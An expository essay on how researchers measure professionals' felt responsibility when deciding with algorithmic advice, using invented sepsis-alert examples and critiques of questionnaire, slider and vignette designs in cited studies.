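# Measuring professionals' felt responsibility in studies of algorithmic advice

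## Deciding what is to be measured

Felt responsibility is a person's own sense that a decision and its consequences are theirs to answer for. Researchers have tried to measure it since at least the 1970s, at first as a feature of ordinary jobs. It has become a practical concern in studies of algorithmic advice, meaning a recommendation, score or alert from a computer system that a person may follow or reject. Physicians, pilots, loan officers and managers now make decisions with such advice, and often they still have the final say and sign for the decision. A researcher who wants to know whether they also feel responsible must first decide which feeling to measure, because people call several different feelings "responsibility" in conversation.

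An invented case, with invented numbers, makes the differences easier to see. Emergency physicians in a city hospital must decide whether to treat patients for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Software estimates each patient's risk from vital signs and blood results, and shows an alert when the risk passes a threshold. The physician can then order antibiotics and intravenous fluids, or dismiss the alert. Delaying treatment can kill a patient who has sepsis, but a large volume of fluid can harm a patient with a weak heart. In one month, the department sees 200 patients with a possible infection. The alert appears for 40 of them, of whom 16 have sepsis. Of the 160 patients without an alert, 4 also have sepsis.

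### Why oversight depends on the answer

Hospitals and regulators rely on that physician. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, give two reasons for putting a human in charge of an automated system in safety-critical work: the human should reduce the risk, and somebody should bear responsibility if things go wrong. Both reasons are weaker if the physician signs orders that she regards as the machine's. She may look less carefully for the weak heart that the software missed, and the hospital will hold her responsible for a choice in which she had little part. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers without real control can become scapegoats.

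Researchers cannot infer felt responsibility from a job description. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) use the term role responsibility for the duties that an organisation assigns to an operator. A physician who thinks each alert through has the same duties as one who just clicks "accept". Douer and Meyer also argue that a human in the loop may contribute very little when the system's abilities far exceed the human's. A physician can feel wholly responsible and still follow bad advice. The feeling is at most one part of good oversight, which is a reason to measure it separately from the other parts.

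### What felt responsibility is not

Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome that a person's own contribution brought about. Douer and Meyer calculate this share from the uncertainty that remains once the advice is known. Suppose that one physician had charge of all 200 patients and treated only the 40 with an alert. Her choices could all be predicted from the alerts, so Douer and Meyer would put her share at zero. She might still feel that all 200 decisions were hers. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal from felt responsibility by computing people's contributions and also asking people to rate their own.

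Felt accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone who can reward or punish. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, break it into four parts: an audience that matters to the person, a possible evaluation, a possible demand for an explanation, and consequences that depend on the evaluation. Because it is a state of mind, the evaluation need never take place. Hall and colleagues concede that some of the literature uses "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, and that many researchers treat responsibility as a part of accountability in which people serve as their own audience. Others distinguish the two by whether there is an external audience. This distinction is more useful for a study of algorithmic advice because researchers can remove the audience and test whether people still feel responsible. A physician who knows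 that nobody will ever review her charts, for example, may still feel responsible for a patient.

Legal liability means being answerable in law, for instance by having to pay damages, and courts decide it. A questionnaire can record only what a physician expects a court to decide, which differs from both her actual liability and how responsible she feels. Blame by others is a separate judgement that patients, colleagues or newspaper readers make about her, possibly without her knowledge.

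The sense of agency is narrower and more bodily than felt responsibility. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, defines it as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. A physician who clicks "order antibiotics" and watches the order appear has that experience in full. But she may not feel responsible for the decision to treat, just as a clerk who types a letter may not feel responsible for its contents.

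Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", such as an idea one came up with or a desk one has used for years. A physician who helped choose the alert software may feel that way about it yet feel no responsibility for what a colleague does with it. Trust is an attitude toward the system, whereas felt responsibility concerns oneself. A physician who trusts the alert completely may still believe that she must defend her decision to rely on it.

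Two invented physicians show how much felt responsibility can differ from exposure to blame. Dr. Brandt works under a rule that every sepsis alert requires treatment within the hour unless a senior colleague signs an exception. An alert appears for a man with heart failure. She thinks his heart explains his symptoms, but no senior colleague is free, so she orders the required fluids. His lungs fill with fluid and he goes to intensive care. Her name is on the order and she expects a lawsuit, but she thinks the hospital made the decision when it wrote the rule. Dr. Moyle takes over a patient at shift change, along with a colleague's diagnosis of dehydration. He examines her, agrees with the diagnosis and dismisses a sepsis alert. She has sepsis, and she dies. He feels responsible for her death, even though a review finds that any competent physician would have done the same, the family thanks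 him, and no lawyer calls.

The ratings below are also invented and run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Both physicians give their ratings a month later, when Dr. Moyle's review is over.

| Statement put to the physician | Dr. Brandt | Dr. Moyle |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility: "This decision was mine to answer for." | 2 | 7 |
| Felt accountability: "I expect to have to justify this decision to people who can punish me." | 7 | 2 |
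| Expected legal liability: "I expect a claim for damages." | 6 | 1 |
| Sense of agency: "I was in control of what I did at the screen." | 6 | 6 |
| Psychological ownership: "The diagnosis felt like my own." | 1 | 3 |
| Trust: "I can rely on the alert." | 3 | 5 |

A researcher who asked only about lawsuits would have called Dr. Brandt more responsible than Dr. Moyle. One who averaged all six answers would have given Dr. Brandt 4.2 and Dr. Moyle 4.0 and concluded that they hardly differ.

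### A feeling without its grounds

Whether Dr. Moyle really is responsible is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. There must be a causal connection between the person and the outcome, and the person must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences and must have been free to act without compulsion. Causing an outcome is therefore not enough to be responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect, and it is doubtful that anyone should blame him.

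According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the knowledge condition seems to require that a person be aware of what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and her alternatives. Dr. Brandt would need to know that the button orders a large volume of fluid, that harming a patient for no good reason is wrong, that fluid might harm this patient, and that she could ask for an exception. Some philosophers deny that awareness of alternatives is necessary, and many hold that she need not have foreseen the harm if she could reasonably have done so. Ignorance does not always excuse a person. A gym employee who mistakes a treadmill's button for a light switch and injures a woman standing on the belt may still be to blame if he threw away the instruction booklet unread. A physician who skipped the training session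 on the alert is in much the same position.

Computers make these conditions harder to meet. A nurse typed in the temperature, a committee set the threshold, engineers built the model, and Dr. Brandt placed the order. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing and overconfidence all contributed, so investigators found it hard to blame any one person. Opaque scores also weaken the knowledge condition, because a physician who cannot see how the software reached its estimate has trouble judging when to doubt it.

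People can feel responsible for harm that was not their fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, and called the driver's feeling agent-regret. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which one is causally but not morally responsible. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, distinguishes it from guilt, which belongs to wrongdoing, and from a bystander's regret, which is about the death but not about having caused it. He discusses a real driver, referred to as Patricia, who hit and killed a motorcyclist when the sun blinded her. She grew impatient when friends told her that it was only an accident: "I still feel responsible for it, and I am." Wojtowicz treats her as faultless for the sake of the argument, but admits that the real case may be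 murkier.

Patricia did at least cause the death, but people can also feel responsible for outcomes they did not cause. Haggard points out that the sense of agency can be wrong in both directions. People sometimes feel they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for its outcome. Felt responsibility is presumably open to the same errors. Dr. Moyle might go on feeling as he did even if a post-mortem showed that his patient had been beyond help before she arrived.

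A physician's rating of her own responsibility is therefore not evidence of whether she deserves blame. The wording of the question also matters. Dr. Moyle can agree that the death is his to answer for while denying that he did anything wrong, so a question about "fault" or "guilt" would not capture what he feels.

### Before the decision and after the outcome

Felt responsibility can be forward-looking or backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility is a sense of duty, as when a physician who sees an alert feels that it is up to her to get this right. Backward-looking responsibility comes once the result is known, when she takes credit if the patient recovers or feels guilt or agent-regret if he does not. The best-known questionnaire item on the subject measures the backward-looking kind. In *The Job Diagnostic Survey* (Hackman and Oldham, 1974), workers said whether they should "personally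 take the credit or blame for the results" of their work.

When professionals are asked afterwards how responsible they felt, the outcome influences their answers. Two physicians who took equal care over equally doubtful alerts will probably answer differently if one patient went home and the other died. Felt accountability raises a separate timing problem. According to the theory that Hall and colleagues set out, people who know beforehand that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know tend to criticise their own reasoning in advance, while people who find out only afterwards tend to look for justifications for what they have already done.

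The forward-looking feeling of responsibility matters more for oversight because only it can still change the decision being made. It is also harder to measure, because interrupting a physician at the screen to ask how responsible she feels may make her more careful.

### Who does the rating

Dr. Brandt's rating of her own responsibility and a stranger's rating of it measure different things. The stranger has no access to her feeling, so his rating measures how much he blames her. Haggard draws the same contrast using the law, where a defendant reports on her own agency and a court makes a third-person judgement that may contradict her.

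Hackman and Oldham wrote a parallel form of their questionnaire on which supervisors or outside observers could describe a job, including how much freedom it allowed, but they left out every question about the worker's feelings. Their theory holds that freedom on the job increases felt responsibility, so an observer could report on the supposed cause, but only the worker could report on the effect. They also asked workers how most people in the same job feel. Workers may answer this more openly than questions about themselves, but they are still partly guessing.

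Many studies collect both self-ratings and observer ratings from the same person. Faas and colleagues had participants oversee a simulated delivery drone and then rate the moral responsibility of the human overseer, the system and its developer. Because the participant was the overseer, the first rating is a self-rating and the other two are observer ratings. Separate questions work better here than asking participants to divide a fixed total of responsibility, because a person may hold the developer fully responsible without feeling any less responsible herself.

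### Scales, vignettes, proxies and checks

A scale is a set of statements or questions whose graded answers a researcher combines into one score. Hackman and Oldham measured felt responsibility with six items, each with seven steps, and worded some of the survey's items in reverse, so that agreement indicated less of the feeling. The researcher converts a reversed answer on a seven-step item by subtracting it from 8. For example, if a physician answers 6, 5, 7, 6 and 6 to five direct items and 2 to a reversed one, the 2 becomes a 6 and her average is 6. Hackman and Oldham's definition combines feeling "accountable" and feeling "responsible", which researchers studying algorithmic advice would want to measure separately. Their items also concern a whole job, while such researchers usually need to measure the feeling about one decision.

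A vignette is a short written case that participants read and judge, and whose details the researcher varies. If half the participants read that Dr. Brandt agreed with the alert and half read that she doubted it, any difference in their average ratings beyond chance would come from that detail. Participants give a kind of self-rating if they imagine themselves in her place, and an observer's rating if they judge her.

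Scales and vignettes with questions about the participants themselves measure stated responsibility, which is what participants report about their own responsibility. Enacted responsibility is behaviour that researchers take as a sign of responsibility, such as opening the blood results before accepting an alert. Such an action is a behavioural proxy for a feeling that researchers cannot observe. The inference is always open to challenge, since a physician may open the results out of habit or because she distrusts the software. Laboratory research on the sense of agency uses a different proxy. People who cause a tone by pressing a key judge the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were, and researchers treat this difference as a sign of the feeling of control. In the standard version, the tone follows the press by a quarter of a second, which is far shorter than the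 hours a treatment can take to work.

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants noticed an experimental change or felt it as the researcher intended. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) told half the players of a computer simulation that an interview would follow and the other half that nobody was collecting data. All of them then rated, on a seven-point scale, how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. Wilkins presented this question as a measure of accountability, and in effect it checks whether the announcement worked. The check is slightly flawed because people can be prepared to justify a decision without expecting to have to. For example, a physician who keeps thorough notes would score high even if she were sure that nobody would ask about her decisions.

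## Writing and testing the rating questions

A researcher who has chosen to measure felt responsibility needs questions that physicians will understand as she intends. She can use one statement or several, ask about the physician alone or about the software too, and write new questions or reuse existing ones.

### One statement for each party

The shortest format is a single statement that participants rate by how much they agree. Faas and colleagues used three of these, each with seven steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first was "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." The other two replaced "I" with "the system" and "the developer of the system". They took the wording from Hinds, Roberts and Jones's 2004 study of people working with robots.

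The 274 online participants watched ten short videos of drone flights. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Software greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everybody had a crash to rate.

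Participants with only one action left felt less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four and six actions, which did not differ significantly from one another. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without necessarily weakening felt responsibility, as long as some meaningful choice remains.

The item's wording makes this result hard to interpret. Someone who had only one button to press, and saw the drone crash after pressing it, may reject "I was responsible" because she thinks she played no part in causing the crash, or because she feels she was never answerable for the flight. Participants with one action also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, which fits the first reading. Faas and colleagues call the item a measure of moral responsibility, but it does not contain the word "moral".

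They also contradict themselves about the ratings of the system. In the abstract, they write that judgments about the AI and its developer "did not change between conditions", but in the results they report a significant overall test for the system (H = 11.35, p < .01) and a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. H comes from the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers from lowest to highest and compares the groups' average ranks. Dividing H by one less than the number of participants, here 273, gives the share of the variation in ranks that the groups account for. That share is 36% for participants' own responsibility (98.87 / 273) and 4% for the system (11.35 / 273). If the results section is correct, the abstract is right about the developer and wrong about the system, although the effect there was small.

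The contradiction affects what we can conclude from the study. If participants with one action rated the system as more responsible, they may have passed some of their own responsibility to it. If they did not, the responsibility they gave up went to none of the parties they rated. Faas and colleagues write only that the system's ratings "varied more" with one action than with six, which does not show whether the ratings were higher or lower.

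### Dividing responsibility on a slider

Researchers cannot use a slider that splits responsibility between two parties to find out whether it went elsewhere. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine assessing bank loans with either an AI or a human colleague. After a discriminatory mistake, participants divided responsibility between themselves and the teammate on a slider from 0 to 100. A participant who gives herself 70 automatically gives her teammate 30, even if she believes that both of them are fully responsible.

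Three hypothetical physicians illustrate how much information is lost when respondents use a slider to divide 100 points of responsibility between themselves and the software. Each physician first rates her own responsibility and the software's separately, from 0 to 100, and then sets the slider in proportion to those ratings.

| Physician | Own responsibility | Software's responsibility | Own share on the slider |
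|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Adeyemi | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Dr. Lind | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Dr. Costa, before she hears of a fault in the software | 90 | 30 | 75 |
| Dr. Costa, after she hears of it | 90 | 90 | 50 |

Dr. Adeyemi and Dr. Lind have the same slider score, though one feels that the decision was hers to answer for and the other hardly does. Dr. Costa's share drops by 25 points after she learns of the fault, although she feels just as responsible as before. A researcher who used only the slider would wrongly report that the news had made her feel less responsible.

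The same ambiguity affects the main finding of Nyilasy and colleagues, that people assign themselves a larger share of responsibility when working with an AI than with a human colleague. They may feel more responsible, or they may think an AI is less responsible than a colleague. In later studies, Nyilasy and colleagues averaged three sliders instead of using one, which makes the score steadier but does not resolve the ambiguity.

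Sliders suit a study of how people divide blame between two parties, and they stop participants from giving everybody the top rating. But a researcher can calculate shares from separate ratings afterwards, not the other way round.

### Scales borrowed from other fields

Many researchers borrow questions to benefit from earlier testing and to compare their results with other people's. But they can't reliably tell from a scale's name which questions it contains.

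Four of Hackman and Oldham's six items are about the worker herself, such as whether she finds it hard to care if the work gets done right, and two are about what most people in the job feel. Because the items cover a whole job, a physician who answers them is averaging over months of work, most of it without an alert on the screen. Changing "this job" to "this decision" would solve that problem. But the item about taking "the credit or blame" would still combine two ideas, since a physician might accept the blame for a death but give the nurses the credit for a recovery.

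Researchers can also use the Job Diagnostic Survey without measuring felt responsibility. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of an office meeting in which an AI assistant made suggestions to the team lead. They used the survey's questions on skill variety, task identity, task significance, autonomy and feedback, all of which describe the job. Hackman and Oldham treated autonomy as a cause of felt responsibility, so a high autonomy score is at best an indirect sign of the feeling.

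Ghosh and colleagues measured ownership with the territoriality, self-efficacy and accountability parts of the Psychological Ownership Questionnaire, which Avey and colleagues published in 2009. They left out the other two parts, belongingness and self-identity. They describe accountability as a "sense of duty and responsibility". Participants who took the team lead's point of view rated accountability at an average of 5.72 out of 7 when a competent assistant spoke only if asked, and 4.53 when it kept intervening.

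The original accountability items are mostly about willingness to challenge people when something in the organisation is wrong, which is different from felt responsibility. A physician who regularly complains to the committee that bought the alert software could score high on them and still feel that the software is responsible for her sepsis orders. Ghosh and colleagues also altered the wording, with the publisher's permission, so evidence that the original items work does not necessarily apply to the altered ones.

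Scales of felt accountability concern the audience a person answers to. Hochwarter and colleagues wrote a general one for employees, with statements about having to explain one's actions and being answerable to top management. Overman and colleagues wrote one for the public sector, in which people rate their relationship with a particular body they answer to, including its legitimacy and expertise. Either would be useful in a study comparing physicians who expect a review of their charts with physicians who do not. But Dr. Moyle, who felt responsible for a death though he expected no punishment, would score low on both.

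None of these scales comes with evidence that it works for professionals who make single decisions with algorithmic advice. A scale validated for that purpose may exist, but recent studies have not converged on one. Faas and colleagues used single items from robot research, and Ghosh and colleagues adapted a questionnaire about organisations. The closest attempt, Yildiz's *The Human in Command* (2021), surveyed staff at two hospitals and a consulting company about a related concept, moral autonomy, defined as having the responsibility and authority for moral supervision of a situation and of the decision support system. The survey had too few respondents to confirm that the statements grouped together as planned.

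Better-tested scales exist for other related concepts. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a 13-item scale with statements such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". One group of items is headed "Reflection on responsible AI" but includes an item about effects on the environment. A researcher who searched only for the word "responsible" could easily pick the wrong scale.

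### How well the items hang together

Several items are usually better than one because each has its own quirks, which partly cancel out in the average. Averaging helps only if the items measure something in common. Cronbach's alpha, which normally ranges from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the items of a scale vary together. Researchers commonly treat values of 0.7 or higher as acceptable.

Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) obtained a far lower value in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*. In the second phase of their study, 68 clinicians each read one of three vignettes, assigned by the clinician's day of birth, which is close to random assignment. In the first, an AI in intensive care recommended a treatment that departed from clinical guidelines. In the second, an emergency team had to decide quickly while clinicians and the AI disagreed.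 In the third, the AI proposed an individual treatment outside the guidelines for a cancer patient, who then shared in the decision. The clinicians then rated nine statements from 1 to 5, three each on explainability, trustworthiness and responsibility.

The average responsibility rating was 4.33 and differed little between the vignettes (4.36 for intensive care, 4.16 for the emergency and 4.45 for the cancer patient). Alpha was 0.35.

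Moldt and colleagues do not make clear whose responsibility their scores describe. In the methods section, they write that clinicians rated the responsibility "of the AI system". In the discussion, they suggest that the high scores may show clinicians continuing to "locate accountability within the physician role". These are different measures, and only the second is close to felt responsibility.

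The formula for alpha shows what a value of 0.35 means. With k items, it is

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items have nothing in common, the variance of the total is just the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more than that, and alpha approaches 1. When all items have the same variance, the formula simplifies to

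alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Three items with an average correlation of 0.15 give 3 × 0.15 / (1 + 2 × 0.15) = 0.45 / 1.30, or about 0.35. The longer formula gives the same answer. If each item has a variance of 1, the item variances add up to 3. The total has a variance of 3 plus twice the three correlations, which is 3.9. Alpha is then 1.5 × (1 − 3 / 3.9), again about 0.35.

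A correlation of 0.15 is so weak that a clinician's answer to one statement would barely help a researcher predict her answer to another. About two thirds of the variation in the averaged score would come from factors specific to single statements, including chance.

Moldt and colleagues reply that each scale had only three items, which captured "related but distinct aspects" of a broad idea. The small number of items is the weaker part of this defence, because Ghosh and colleagues also used three accountability items and reached an alpha of 0.80, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.57. Adding items raises alpha, but with correlations of 0.15 a scale would need 14 items to reach 0.7.

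The better explanation is that the statements covered different aspects of responsibility. If one was about who decides, another about who bears the consequences and a third about who must explain the decision, a clinician could sensibly agree with one and not the others. The average of the three would then have no clear meaning, and researchers would learn more from each statement separately.

A high alpha can also be misleading. *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.911 for three items that ask about different things: whether the AI felt human-like, whether its answers were practical and whether the participant would use it again. People who liked the system may have rated it highly on all three, and a high alpha can result from such general liking as well as from a single underlying feeling.

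A long scale can also have a high alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated. Eighteen items with an average correlation of 0.15 would have an alpha of 0.76, which is above the usual threshold. Researchers should therefore report the number of items and their average correlation next to alpha.

### Answers crowded at the top

A ceiling effect occurs when answers crowd at the top of a scale and leave little room to detect differences. Suppose ten physicians rate "This decision was mine to answer for" from 1 to 7. One answers 5, two answer 6 and seven answer 7, for an average of 6.6. The hospital then redesigns the alert, and every physician feels one point more responsible. Those who had answered 7 can only answer 7 again, so the average rises by only 0.3, to 6.9, although the real increase was 1.

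Decreases are easier to detect than increases, because people at the top of the scale can still move down. So a ceiling is a bigger problem for a study testing whether training strengthens felt responsibility than for one testing whether alerts weaken it. But the scale can also miss a decrease if physicians feel so responsible at first that they would still choose 7 after it.

Responsibility scores in the study by Moldt and colleagues were close enough to the top of the scale to be a problem. The average of 4.33 was 0.67 below the maximum, slightly less than one standard deviation (0.69). This crowding may also have lowered alpha, because items with little variation have little room to vary together. The results for their explainability scale are consistent with this. Its alpha was 0.69 in the emergency vignette, where the average was 3.92, but 0.12 in the cancer vignette, where the average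 was 4.54 and the answers were closer together. These values are rough because each vignette had only 21 to 24 clinicians.

The difference in responsibility between the three vignettes was not significant (p = .37), but the study was too small to show that clinicians feel equally responsible whatever the context. Moldt and colleagues calculate that, with 68 clinicians, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the vignettes accounted for about 13% of the variation in scores. The observed share was 3%. If that were the true share, they would have needed a little over 300 clinicians for the same chance.

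Low consistency adds to the problem because noise widens the spread of the scores, so a difference looks smaller relative to that spread. If the alpha of 0.35 is a fair estimate of reliability, a true difference of half a standard deviation would appear as roughly 0.3 standard deviations (0.5 × √0.35).

The vignettes also differed in several ways at once. Time pressure could have lowered felt responsibility while disagreement with the AI raised it, leaving the average unchanged. All the clinicians came from one programme in medical teaching, which may have attracted people who think about responsibility more than most. Moldt and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that context makes no difference.

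Adding steps to the scale does little to reduce a ceiling effect, because people who fully agree will choose the top step whether it is a 5 or a 10. A statement that is harder to agree with works better. Nearly every physician will agree that she was responsible for her decision, but fewer will agree that "this decision would be mine to answer for even if the software turned out to be faulty", so answers to the second statement will be more informative.

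### From draft to finished questions

Drafting begins with the definition of felt responsibility, which the researcher applies to a single decision about sepsis treatment. She might write a dozen statements in the hope of keeping four. These could be among her first attempts:

- "I was responsible for this patient."
- "The decision to treat was mine to answer for."
- "I just carried out the software's recommendation." (reversed)
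- "It would be my fault if the patient came to harm, and I would have to explain myself."

She can reject the last question without testing it. It combines two ideas, fault in the first half and accountability in the second, and she wants to measure neither. She needs to test the other questions with physicians to find out what is wrong with them.

The researcher interviews eight or ten physicians who work with such alerts, one at a time. Each physician recalls a recent alert, answers the statements aloud, and explains in her own words what each one meant and why she chose that number. The researcher avoids explaining the statements, because nobody will be there to explain them in the real survey. If several physicians agree with the first statement because their names were on the chart, they have answered a question about their assigned duties. If another agrees with the third because she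 clicked "accept", although she had spent ten minutes checking the blood results first, she has described an action without saying how she felt.

The researcher replaces the first statement with "I felt that it was up to me to get this decision right" and the third with "This decision felt like somebody else's to answer for." She then repeats the interviews with a few new physicians, since rewording can introduce new faults.

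Such interviews can also show whether people agree on what a noun refers to. In the drone study, participants could have taken "the system" to mean the drone's autopilot or the software that greyed out the buttons. Moldt and colleagues tested their first-phase questionnaire on 13 people and made small changes for clarity. Yildiz used interviews to improve the survey before sending it out.

The researcher then pilots the questionnaire with perhaps 60 physicians, who answer it exactly as participants in the main study will. The pilot should include questions about felt accountability and expected liability, so that she can see whether physicians distinguish these from felt responsibility. She first checks how the answers to each statement are spread. If 48 of the 60 physicians choose the top answer to a statement, she needs a version that fewer will fully agree with. She then checks how the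 statements correlate. Four statements with an average correlation of 0.45 would give an alpha of about 0.77, which is good enough for most purposes. Deleting the statement that correlates least with the others will often raise alpha, but she should reread it first. It may be badly worded, or it may be the only one about consequences, in which case deleting it would make the scale more consistent but leave out part of felt responsibility.

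With a much larger sample, usually several hundred people, a researcher can use factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together. An item's loading is how strongly it is connected to a group. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) started with 33 items for its trust scale and kept the 27 whose loading on one group was at least twice as high as on any other. Under this rule, she would drop a statement with a loading of 0.60 on felt responsibility and 0.35 on felt accountability, because 0.60 is less than twice 0.35.

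Yildiz regrouped the statements into six new themes, although the sample was too small to support this kind of sorting. Staff at another hospital might well produce different themes.

The researcher should test any changes she makes after the pilot on physicians who did not take part in it. Some items look good in a small pilot by luck, and only new answers can show which ones. She then finalizes the wording before the main study begins and publishes every item in full with the results, including whose responsibility each one is about.

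## Building the written case

A statement such as "This decision was mine to answer for" needs a decision to refer to. Researchers can rarely question physicians right after a real alert, and no two real patients are alike, so many researchers write a vignette instead. The drawback is that the physician has only read about the decision.

### Details that change the answers

Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether it matters if a vignette says "you" or names somebody else in the fourth of their studies of imagined bank lending. Some of the 601 participants read that they had worked on the loans, and the others read about an employee called Jo. When the work was shared with an AI, participants gave themselves 55.64 points on the slider from 0 to 100, while those who read about Jo gave Jo 64.10. When it was shared with a human colleague, the figures were 45.30 and 55.08. Changing "you" to "Jo"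 moved the answers about as much as replacing the human colleague with an AI. A researcher interested in felt responsibility should therefore write "you", although a physician who has never lost a patient in the way described can only guess how she would feel.

The case must also state whether the physician followed the advice and whether the advice was right. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, varied both in a survey of 1,653 members of the German public. Each participant read one of 16 versions of a story in which a physician examined an image of a patient's breast for a tumour, with advice from an AI or a colleague. Participants then rated the moral responsibility of the physician, the adviser and several others from 0 to 6. The colleague's rating was 4.66 when the physician followed their wrong advice, but 2.02 when the physician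 overruled their correct advice. The AI's rating fell in the same way, from 2.72 to 0.87, while the physician's rating hardly changed.

A difference between human and AI advisers may disappear if the physician in the story rejects the advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had behaved generously or selfishly after receiving advice. When those people had followed the advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (37.50 against 34.95 for generous behaviour, 37.79 against 35.74 for selfish behaviour). These differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation. When those people had rejected the advice, there was no detectable difference.

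How the story ends is a separate choice, but researchers can easily tie it to the others by accident. In the tumour story, following right advice always leads to a correct diagnosis and following wrong advice always leads to an incorrect one, so nobody can tell whether participants reacted to the bad advice or to its result. In medicine, the quality of the advice and the result don't have to match, since a patient can die of sepsis even when the physician treats it correctly.

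Finally, the researcher needs something to compare the software with. A version with a human adviser shows whether software differs from a person, and a version with no adviser shows whether advice matters. *How Human-AI Collaboration Affects Attribution of Responsibility*, by Passlack, Heyder and colleagues, uses both. Its cases have no advice, human advice with high or low expertise, or algorithmic advice with high or low accuracy, and each ends in success or failure. This design requires ten versions, but it can separate the effect of the advice's source from the effect of its quality.

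### A sepsis case in four versions

A smaller design varies two details, with two options each. Here is one for the sepsis alert, with the changing details in brackets:

> You are the physician in charge of an emergency department at night. A 71-year-old man has a fever and a fast pulse. [The hospital's sepsis software / A colleague who has read his chart] warns that he may have sepsis and recommends antibiotics and fluids. About four in ten such warnings turn out to be right. You could dismiss the warning, but you decide to treat him. Blood tests later confirm that he had sepsis. [He goes home after a week. / He dies the next day.]

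Each physician reads one version, which a computer picks at random. If she read all four, she would see what the study was about and might adjust her answers to fit. She then rates her felt responsibility from 1 to 7 on the items from the pilot. Suppose the averages come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Adviser | Patient recovers | Patient dies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
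| Colleague | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Average | 5.65 | 5.15 | 5.4 |

Physicians with the software feel 0.2 points more responsible on average. If this difference is not due to chance, the change of adviser caused it, because nothing else in the vignette differs. But physicians may read more into the word "software" than the researcher intended. Some will assume the software is right more often than the four times in ten stated in the vignette, so she should ask them afterwards how reliable they thought the warning was.

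The death lowers felt responsibility by 0.5 points. Since the physician did the same thing in both versions, and the advice was right in both, the outcome alone accounts for the drop. We can infer little from this about how responsible physicians feel at the screen, before they know the outcome.

The most informative comparison is between the two rows. The death lowers the ratings by 0.8 with the software but by 0.2 with the colleague. We would expect this pattern if people claimed the credit when they succeeded with software and blamed it when they failed. A researcher who had written only the fatal ending would have found averages of 5.1 and 5.2 and concluded that the adviser made almost no difference. Detecting a difference between two differences takes far more participants than detecting either difference alone.

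None of the four versions can show whether advice weakens felt responsibility, because every physician had an adviser. Suppose that physicians who decided alone would average 6.3. Then "physicians feel more responsible with software than with a colleague" would be true, and so would "software makes physicians feel less responsible", compared with deciding alone. Two research teams could report these as opposite findings when they had only used different comparisons.

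The design also omits wrong advice and rejected advice, which matter a good deal to anyone who relies on physicians to catch the software's mistakes. Adding either one doubles the number of versions to eight, and adding both makes sixteen.

### Sharing the blame with an AI

The four bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues had 1,801 participants. In each study, an audit found the team responsible for a mistake: discriminatory lending, loans that clients could not repay or, in one version, misnumbered files. People assigned a larger share of responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI, an effect the researchers call AI-Induced Human Responsibility. The table gives the average slider scores. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two scores in standard deviations.

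| Study | Participants | Person rated | Beside an AI | Beside a human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both parts | Other employee | 64.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Other employee | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Self | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
| 4, self | 601 in both parts | Self | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |
| 4, other | | Other employee | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |

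(For serious harm in Study 2, the overview table by Nyilasy and colleagues has 65.59, but the 64.59 in their text fits their effect size and their other calculations.)

The direction is the same in all six comparisons. In Study 1, however, participants alongside an AI still rated their own responsibility below the midpoint of 50, at 47.81, compared with 40.81 for those with a human colleague. With around 150 people in each group, 47.81 could differ from an even split by chance, but 40.81 is clearly below one. It might be more accurate to say that people shifted some of the blame to a human colleague but not to an AI.

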